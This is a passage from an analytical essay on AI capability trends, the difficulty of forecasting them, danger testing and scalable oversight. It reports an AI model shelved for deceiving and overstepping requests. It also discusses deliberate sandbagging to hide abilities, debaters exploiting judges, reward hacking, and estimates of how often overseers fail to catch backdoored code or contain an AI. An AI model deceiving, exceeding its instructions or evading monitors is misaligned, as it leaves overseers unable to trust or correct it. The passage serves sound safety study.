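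The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but METR (2026) stressed that the true value could be anywhere from under two hours to over twenty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that a plausible error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Each doubling also may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

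A larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble ordinary work. Most have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, which also makes them easy to train on. AlphaZero's way of learning has spread furthest in fields such as programming and mathematical proof, where a program can check the work much as the rules of chess determine who won. METR's update added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful.

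Tests on real jobs support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that, at 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those extrapolations convert scores from a different index into METR's units, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it was poor at choosing which measures of success to pursue.

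This kind of autonomy has been growing quickly on tasks whose results can be checked and more slowly on others. In the measurements, the growth looks gradual, with no sudden onset.

### Does high capability require autonomy?

AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be superhuman without acting on anything. Researchers disagree about whether a general system can be too. Drexler's services model kept superhuman ability in separate services without an overall planner. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants a single general system with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. The paper treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes keeping only the intelligence.

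Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, with a probability for each, and an inference machine uses all of the theories to answer questions:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_{i} P(\text{theory}_i \mid \text{data}) \; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{theory}_i)$$

Suppose an engineer asks whether a new chemical process will cause an explosion. One theory, with a 70 per cent probability of being right, puts the risk at 1 per cent. A rival theory, with a 30 per cent probability, puts it at 20 per cent. The combined risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 6.7 per cent. A system that used only the more probable theory would have answered 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates as a guardrail for other AI. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was too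 high.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs, which only give advice, would lose to agents, which act on their own. He thought agents would have a commercial advantage because a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, which is slow and expensive, and may make the tool useless in share trading. He also argued that agents become more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose what to compute, which examples to study and which experiments to run.

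AlphaZero supports this second reason. It beat a program that examined about 900 times as many positions because it chose its own practice games and chose well which positions to search. Systems sometimes cannot learn how to choose by watching recordings of others, which also supports Gwern's argument. But all AlphaZero's choices were about chess positions, and choosing what to calculate is different from choosing what to do in the world. A Scientist AI could choose its calculations freely while leaving people to run any experiments it proposed. This would slow research wherever experiments are the bottleneck, but it would not obviously make the system less intelligent.

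His commercial argument is harder to answer. A developer could also turn Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks which action is most likely to achieve a goal, then takes it. Customers can therefore add goals even if the design keeps them out of the system. High capability doesn't require autonomy, but it makes autonomy easy to add and profitable.

OpenAI's recent experience shows both the demand for AI that acts without human direction and the risk of it. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond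 what people asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). After an incident earlier in the year involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI says it paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring.

An AI that works without stopping to ask will sometimes exceed its instructions, because it can guess wrongly about what it may do and, if trained on long tasks, is rewarded for finishing them. This is a reason to expect the fault to return as companies train for longer tasks, though one shelved model is too little evidence to tell how strong the tendency is. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index, so the company evidently believes it can reduce the fault and still build capable agents.

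## 2022–2026: can new abilities be predicted?

OpenAI found out how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved only after training it. If nobody can forecast what a larger model will do, experience with smaller ones is weak evidence, and the loss of evidence described earlier begins long before superintelligence. How well people can forecast depends on what they are trying to forecast:

- a model's overall error, meaning how badly it predicts text on average
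- its score on a particular test
- the appearance of an ability that earlier models lacked
- what people will do with the model, and what will follow from that.

Forecasts are excellent for overall error and poor for social effects. Most of the dispute is about test scores and new abilities.

### Scaling laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Developers measure its error by its loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over a large body of text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

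A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters (another name for weights) and as many as 1.5 billion. When the amount of data and the size of the model grew in step with computing power, the loss closely followed

$$L = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

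where $C$ is the computing power used in training and $C_c$ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The improvement is slow but very steady, and some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The shape of the network made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

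OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a practical test of such a law. Shortly after training began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. The formula it used included an extra constant for the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes.

Models improve smoothly when measured by loss. But the loss is an average, so, like the Legg–Hutter score, it can change smoothly while one ability improves suddenly.

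### Abilities that appeared suddenly

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) drew attention to this gap between smooth averages and surprising details. In one of its examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, a version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Gopher, a DeepMind model, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, little better than guessing, while the full model with 280 billion scored 60 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

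Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of these emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. Their examples include:

| Ability | Model that showed it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
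| Adding four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully when questions invite a common mistake | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

Experts had already misjudged the last example, a test called Word in Context. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and OpenAI suggested that the model's design might be at fault and that a model that read text in both directions might do better. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3 but used about eight times the computing power, later passed the test.

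Parameter counts are a poor guide to when an ability will appear, however. Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same computing power. Wei and colleagues also found that on six tasks where small models scored close to chance, the loss on the correct answers was already falling as the models grew, a sign of progress that their scores didn't show.

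### When the scoring rule makes the jump

In 2023 the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered an explanation for that hidden progress. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that many jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer earns a mark only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, it earns the mark with probability $p^{10}$.

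| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy per token rises by about a quarter, while complete answers become more than eight times as common. Researchers would see a leap if they counted only complete answers, but steady improvement if they counted wrong tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes aren't independent, but the real results look much like those the formula gives.

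"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) rescored GPT-3's answers to four-digit additions and two-digit multiplications by counting wrong digits, and the jumps in performance between smaller and larger models became smooth curves. It also used many more questions, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. With enough questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a mark only if the model rates the right option above all the others. The paper also produced similar jumps in image-processing networks by choosing harsh scoring rules.

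However, complete success is often what matters. A bank account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, and a cyberattack that fails at its last step does much less harm than one that works. A smooth rise in accuracy per step can therefore cause a sudden rise in usefulness or danger, even if a scoring rule that gives partial credit shows only gradual improvement.

A scoring rule that gives partial credit can make the threshold foreseeable, though. If accuracy per token has risen steadily from 0.80 to 0.90, researchers can extend the trend and raise the projected accuracy to the tenth power to estimate when complete ten-token answers will become common. This method requires a list of the steps in a task and a way to score each one, which is easy for addition but very hard for running a company. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't claim to have explained every case, and they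 say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain

Some abrupt changes remain even with better scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, which helps explain why parameter counts had been a poor guide. On eight tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (school and professional exams and maths word problems in each language), scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

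Du and colleagues rescored the two sets of exams using the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount, however small, and still found the threshold. A developer whose models all had a loss above 2.2 could not have told from their exam scores when improvement would begin. But scores rose gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so a developer who tested often would have noticed the rise while it was happening. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so other developers can't simply adopt it.

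Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than those in training. The models differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training, yet their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. Average results across many runs could therefore improve smoothly while each model either had the ability or lacked it. A laboratory that can afford to train its largest model only once might not know in advance whether that model will have the ability.

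The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring rules explain some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, and in models' internal workings during a single training run. They still do not know which jumps in behaviour come from a change in how the model works inside.

### Forecasting a test score

Developers often want to predict something more modest, such as how much better the next model will do on a test that current models can partly do. There is conflicting evidence on whether they can. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39 per cent) on which scores rose predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, followed no trend or rose suddenly. Small changes in method also altered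 the result. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer choices.

A team at Apple reported much better results a few months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from computing power:

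$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $Q$ is the share of correct answers, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each test. Under the formula, a score can rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. On 12 popular tests, it predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power to within about 2 percentage points on average. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on school maths problems.

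Differences in method help reconcile these findings. Lourie and colleagues counted only trends close to a straight line as predictable, while Krajewski and colleagues allowed an S-shaped curve and trained all their models in a consistent way. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded from the fit any model that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such results are noisy. Their formula therefore describes how an ability grows once it has appeared, but cannot forecast when it will appear.

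OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 had a similar limit. The company predicted GPT-4's success on part of a programming test from models with at most a thousandth of its computing power, but it excluded the 15 hardest problems, and its method needed problems that the smaller models could solve at least occasionally. In another test, Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from those models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

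The reliability of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that forecasts on one test were useful when the smaller models were trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing power, and unreliable when they were trained with less. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. If the forecasting result holds more widely, a developer might be able to forecast performance about that far ahead, as long as training methods stayed the same.

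Developers now do a great deal of training after a model has learned to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can change scores substantially even when the computing power used for the first stage stays the same. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40 per cent will answer correctly if the three wrong ones get 20 per cent each, but not if one of them gets 45. A forecaster therefore has to predict how probability will be spread over the wrong options as well as how much the right one will get.

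Combining many tests into an index can reduce this noise. Genewein and colleagues recommend benchmark stitching, which estimates an ability level for each model and a difficulty level for each test. Elo ratings similarly allow comparisons between chess players who have never met. Because the tests range from easy to hard, the index can distinguish among both weak and strong models, even after some reach 100 per cent on one test. Such an index is useful for extending the general trend, but it is smooth because it is an average, like the loss, so a dangerous new skill might barely change it.

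### How the forecasters did

People have also forecast AI progress by judgement, and by late 2026 there were enough results to score those forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

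| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
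| AI solving a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers surveyed in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

On the first two tests, Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters. He says he made mistakes because he wasn't sure that a speed-up which began in 2024 would last, and because he misjudged low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, like a rise from 10 to 20, even though it looks trivial. A score that doubled every four months from 2 per cent would gain only two points in the first four months but would pass 60 per cent in 20 months.

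Some people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own project's forecasts and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 per cent in July. Progress was therefore faster than most forecasters expected but slower than the most aggressive scenario described. Forecasters mostly predicted the direction of progress correctly but got the timing wrong, and an error of a few years matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare safeguards.

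AI scores on a test can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

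These two dates, only eight months apart, don't prove on their own that an ability emerged suddenly. Developers released other models in between, and a public test gives them a target. Scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had risen in a similar way, from 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who knew this had reason to expect scores on the new test to rise quickly too, even without knowing which model would achieve them.

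### Cars and medicines

Other technologies besides superintelligence are also hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that nobody could have worked out the social effects of cars and social media from the technology alone, because those effects came from how people used it. Similarly, few people foresaw how many users would adopt chatbots as companions, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. In 2021 Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, published predictions that turned out, in Narayanan and Kapoor's words, "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or national income by now.

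The technical surprises are more unusual. Car makers can't foresee suburbs, but they know roughly how fast next year's model will go. Language models have shown surprising new abilities, such as answering questions in Persian, which Wei and colleagues list as emergent. A chess program can make an unexpected move but won't acquire a skill outside chess. Surprising new abilities therefore separate general systems from narrow ones to some extent. But GPT-3 already had them in 2020, so, like learning from a prompt, they aren't unique to superintelligence.

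Medicines are a closer comparison, because researchers often can't predict what a new drug will do in the human body. In 2006 six volunteers in London took an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals. All six suffered multiple organ failure, though they survived. The animal tests had been a poor guide to the drug's effects in humans, and people worry that evidence about AI could fail to carry over in the same way.

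Drug development copes with such surprises by limiting how many people each one can hurt. Researchers begin with a few volunteers and small doses, and after 2006 experts recommended leaving more time between the first volunteers. If the first failure is small, everyone can learn from it without having predicted it. AI companies can copy much of this by releasing models in stages. Staged release would not help with the failure that Bostrom feared, in which the first bad result leaves no chance to recover. On this comparison, superintelligence would be set apart by the harm a surprise could do, which depends on the system's power as much as on its capability.

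### Would danger tests give warning?

To catch unexpected dangerous abilities, AI companies set capability thresholds that would call for stronger safeguards, then test each new model against them. Anthropic, for example, has one threshold for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in capability.

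The arithmetic of scoring supports this doubt. Suppose a dangerous project has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the project about 1 per cent of the time, and testers who gave it 50 attempts would more likely than not see no successes. If the next model got each step right 90 per cent of the time, it would complete the project 12 per cent of the time, and a model that managed 95 per cent per step would complete it 36 per cent of the time. Testers who counted only complete successes might therefore see no sign of danger in one model and serious danger two models later.

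Testers who scored each step separately would get early warning of the danger, because 80 per cent is already a high score. This is a good reason to design danger tests that measure partial progress. Such tests work best for known weapons, where experts can list the steps. Nobody has the full list for a novel weapon, so this kind of warning is weakest at the higher threshold.

Testers also have to think of the right test. Ganguli and colleagues observed that people may not discover an ability, or even a whole area of competence, until someone happens to give the model a suitable input. They warned that harmful abilities could appear as abruptly as arithmetic had. Results also depend on how testers run the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by almost 30 points between two setups, and a danger test run on the worse of two setups could miss an ability that users later found.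 Even a well-designed test would miss an ability that a model hid by failing on purpose, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

A threshold test can still catch a sudden jump in ability before release, because testers examine the finished model and don't need to have predicted the jump. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company may act on what it finds. Testing before release is adequate protection when the danger comes from the public using the model, but it is too late if the model could do serious harm during training or while the company's own staff were using it.

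To warn of a dangerous ability before training a model, a company would have to predict it. In 2023 OpenAI said that accurately predicting future capabilities was important for safety, and that it planned to record predictions for a range of abilities before training large models. If companies did this for their tests of dangerous abilities and published the predictions and results, outsiders could count how often a model crossed a threshold that its makers did not expect it to reach.

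## 2023–2026: can people supervise systems more capable than themselves?

A danger test is useful only if someone can tell whether the model succeeded, and the same is true of most of the training that makes AI systems behave as people want. If superintelligence differs from narrow AI in the threshold sense, supervision should work until the capability gap reaches a certain size and then stop working. Since 2023, researchers have looked for that point by having weaker supervisors oversee stronger systems on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

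### Why ratings need raters who can judge

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score $r$, usually with this formula:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

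This is the Elo formula in different units. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Raters' accuracy can fall gradually as work gets harder to judge, but the effect of training on their ratings reverses when accuracy drops below 50 per cent. Suppose answer A is right and answer B is wrong but convincing. If raters choose A 55 per cent of the time, A scores 0.2 higher than B, and training pushes the model towards right answers. If they choose A only 45 per cent of the time, A scores 0.2 lower, and the same training makes the model worse. Adding raters helps only if each is right more than half the time. A majority of 101 independent raters will be right about 84 per cent of the time if each is right 55 per cent of the time, but only about 16 per cent of the time if each is right 45 per cent of the time.

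*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. People would not be able to tell reliably whether the code did what they had asked, whether it was safe to run, or whether the assistant was answering their questions about it honestly.

### A small model teaches a larger one

Burns and colleagues had no superhuman assistant to study, so they used a small model in place of the human rater and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The experiment had four steps:

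1. Train a small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy (*weak*).
2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a large model on those labels and measure its accuracy (*result*).
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do (*ceiling*).

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the possible improvement that the large model achieves despite its poor teacher:

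$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small model gets 60 per cent right, the large model gets 75 per cent after learning from it, and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the large model has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75. If the large model copied the small one perfectly, it would also get 60 per cent, and the PGR would be zero.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a good deal from training on text. The teacher's labels mostly show it which task to do, much as solved examples may have done for GPT-3's arithmetic. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

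| Task | PGR with simple training | Best PGR with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers raters prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 30–40%, using correct answers to decide when to stop training |

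The best method for the language tasks rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The best method for chess had each model label examples for a slightly larger one. This hardly helped on the language tasks and did not improve predictions of preferences.

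None of the three tasks showed a sudden failure as the capability gap between supervisor and student widened. Larger students recovered a larger share of the performance gap on the language tasks but a smaller share in chess, and results on predicting preferences were poor at almost every capability gap. The preference task matters most for control because reward models in RLHF predict preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

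When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen every example once, because it was starting to learn the teacher's mistakes. Developers would want to stop training at the peak, but finding it requires correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system would not have.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Their large models had not been trained to predict small models' mistakes, but future models that learn from human writing will be very good at predicting human mistakes and so may copy them more easily. The large models had also probably read examples of people doing similar tasks well, and no such examples exist for superhuman work. To partly check the second problem, the researchers had AlexNet, an early image classifier, teach a stronger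 vision network that was originally trained without labels. The stronger network still did much better than AlexNet. The main experiments also do not test Bostrom's treacherous turn, since the large models had no reason to mislead anyone.

Later work has mostly tried to explain when a student will beat its teacher. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes several results that resemble Pythagoras' theorem. In a simple version,

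$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement}$$

where all three are average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the student's answers differ from the teacher's by 0.09, the student's error is at most 0.16. The useful part is that supervisors can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. But the guarantee assumes, among other things, that the correct rule is among those the student could learn in this training, which supervisors can't confirm on questions they can't answer. A student may also disagree with its teacher because it has learned something false. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits for classification tasks and finds that the quality of the teacher remains a main constraint. The teacher has to be fairly accurate and has to know how sure to be of its answers.

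### Two models argue before a judge

Another approach is to help the supervisor judge better. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. A judge who can't check a long calculation might still be able to check a single line, if one debater points to where the other went wrong. Researchers hope that it's easier to expose a false claim than to defend one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

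*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 non-experts judged debates about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the wider subject.

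| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate raised individual people's accuracy from below 50 per cent to 57.6 per cent. Ratings help rather than harm only when accuracy is above 50 per cent, but 57.6 per cent is still not much better than tossing a coin. The improvement also may not carry over to related topics that the debaters did not discuss. When the second question was about such a topic, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

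The AI judges had less room to improve, and debate gave no comparable gain in most settings. Adding more AI judges did not reliably help either. When similar AI judges discussed their verdicts, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. In more varied groups, the pattern reversed. These results are awkward for developers, who would like AI judges to do most of the supervising because people are slow and expensive.

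Earlier experiments had also given mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse in consultancy than in debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so consultancy may be a weak baseline. Several of the successes came from experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Some of the benefit there came from the debaters quoting the text, which is a smaller achievement than helping judges assess reasoning beyond their own ability.

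In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that advantage by showing the judge everything. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. They scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them gets 50 per cent accuracy but a macro-F1 of 33 out of 100.

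| Problems | Stronger model, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
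| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small differences could be due to chance. Debate helped across the widest gap in the table and failed across two much narrower ones, so the width of the gap did not determine whether debate helped. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule.

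Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved also fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, approving a wrong solution is a more important mistake than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches the model to produce more wrong solutions, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

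A judge who does well on a fixed set of debates may do worse once models are trained to win debates. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments on debate training. In one, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge improved at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than ordinary training with AI feedback.

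### Supervision as a contest

Most of these experiments compare only a few pairs of supervisor and system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the supervisor's success changes across many gaps in capability. They treat supervision as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the supervision. Each AI system has a general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and two ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The difference between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's gives the Guard's chance of winning, by the Elo formula used in chess. They model each role's rating as flat until a system is capable enough to play at all, then rising in a straight line with general ability, then flat again once the system plays perfectly, as is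 possible in noughts and crosses.

Engels and colleagues also studied supervision in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. Whether adding stages helps depends on which side the game favours. Suppose both ratings rise one point for every point of general ability, and Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally capable Houdinis. A Guard then wins half the time against a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With three equal stages, all succeed 56 per cent of the time. If Guards had no advantage, a single stage would succeed 9 per cent of the time, and two stages would both succeed only 6 per cent of the time.

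They fitted the model to four games and estimated the chance of success at a gap of 400 general Elo points, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | Supervisor's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI contained | 9.4% |

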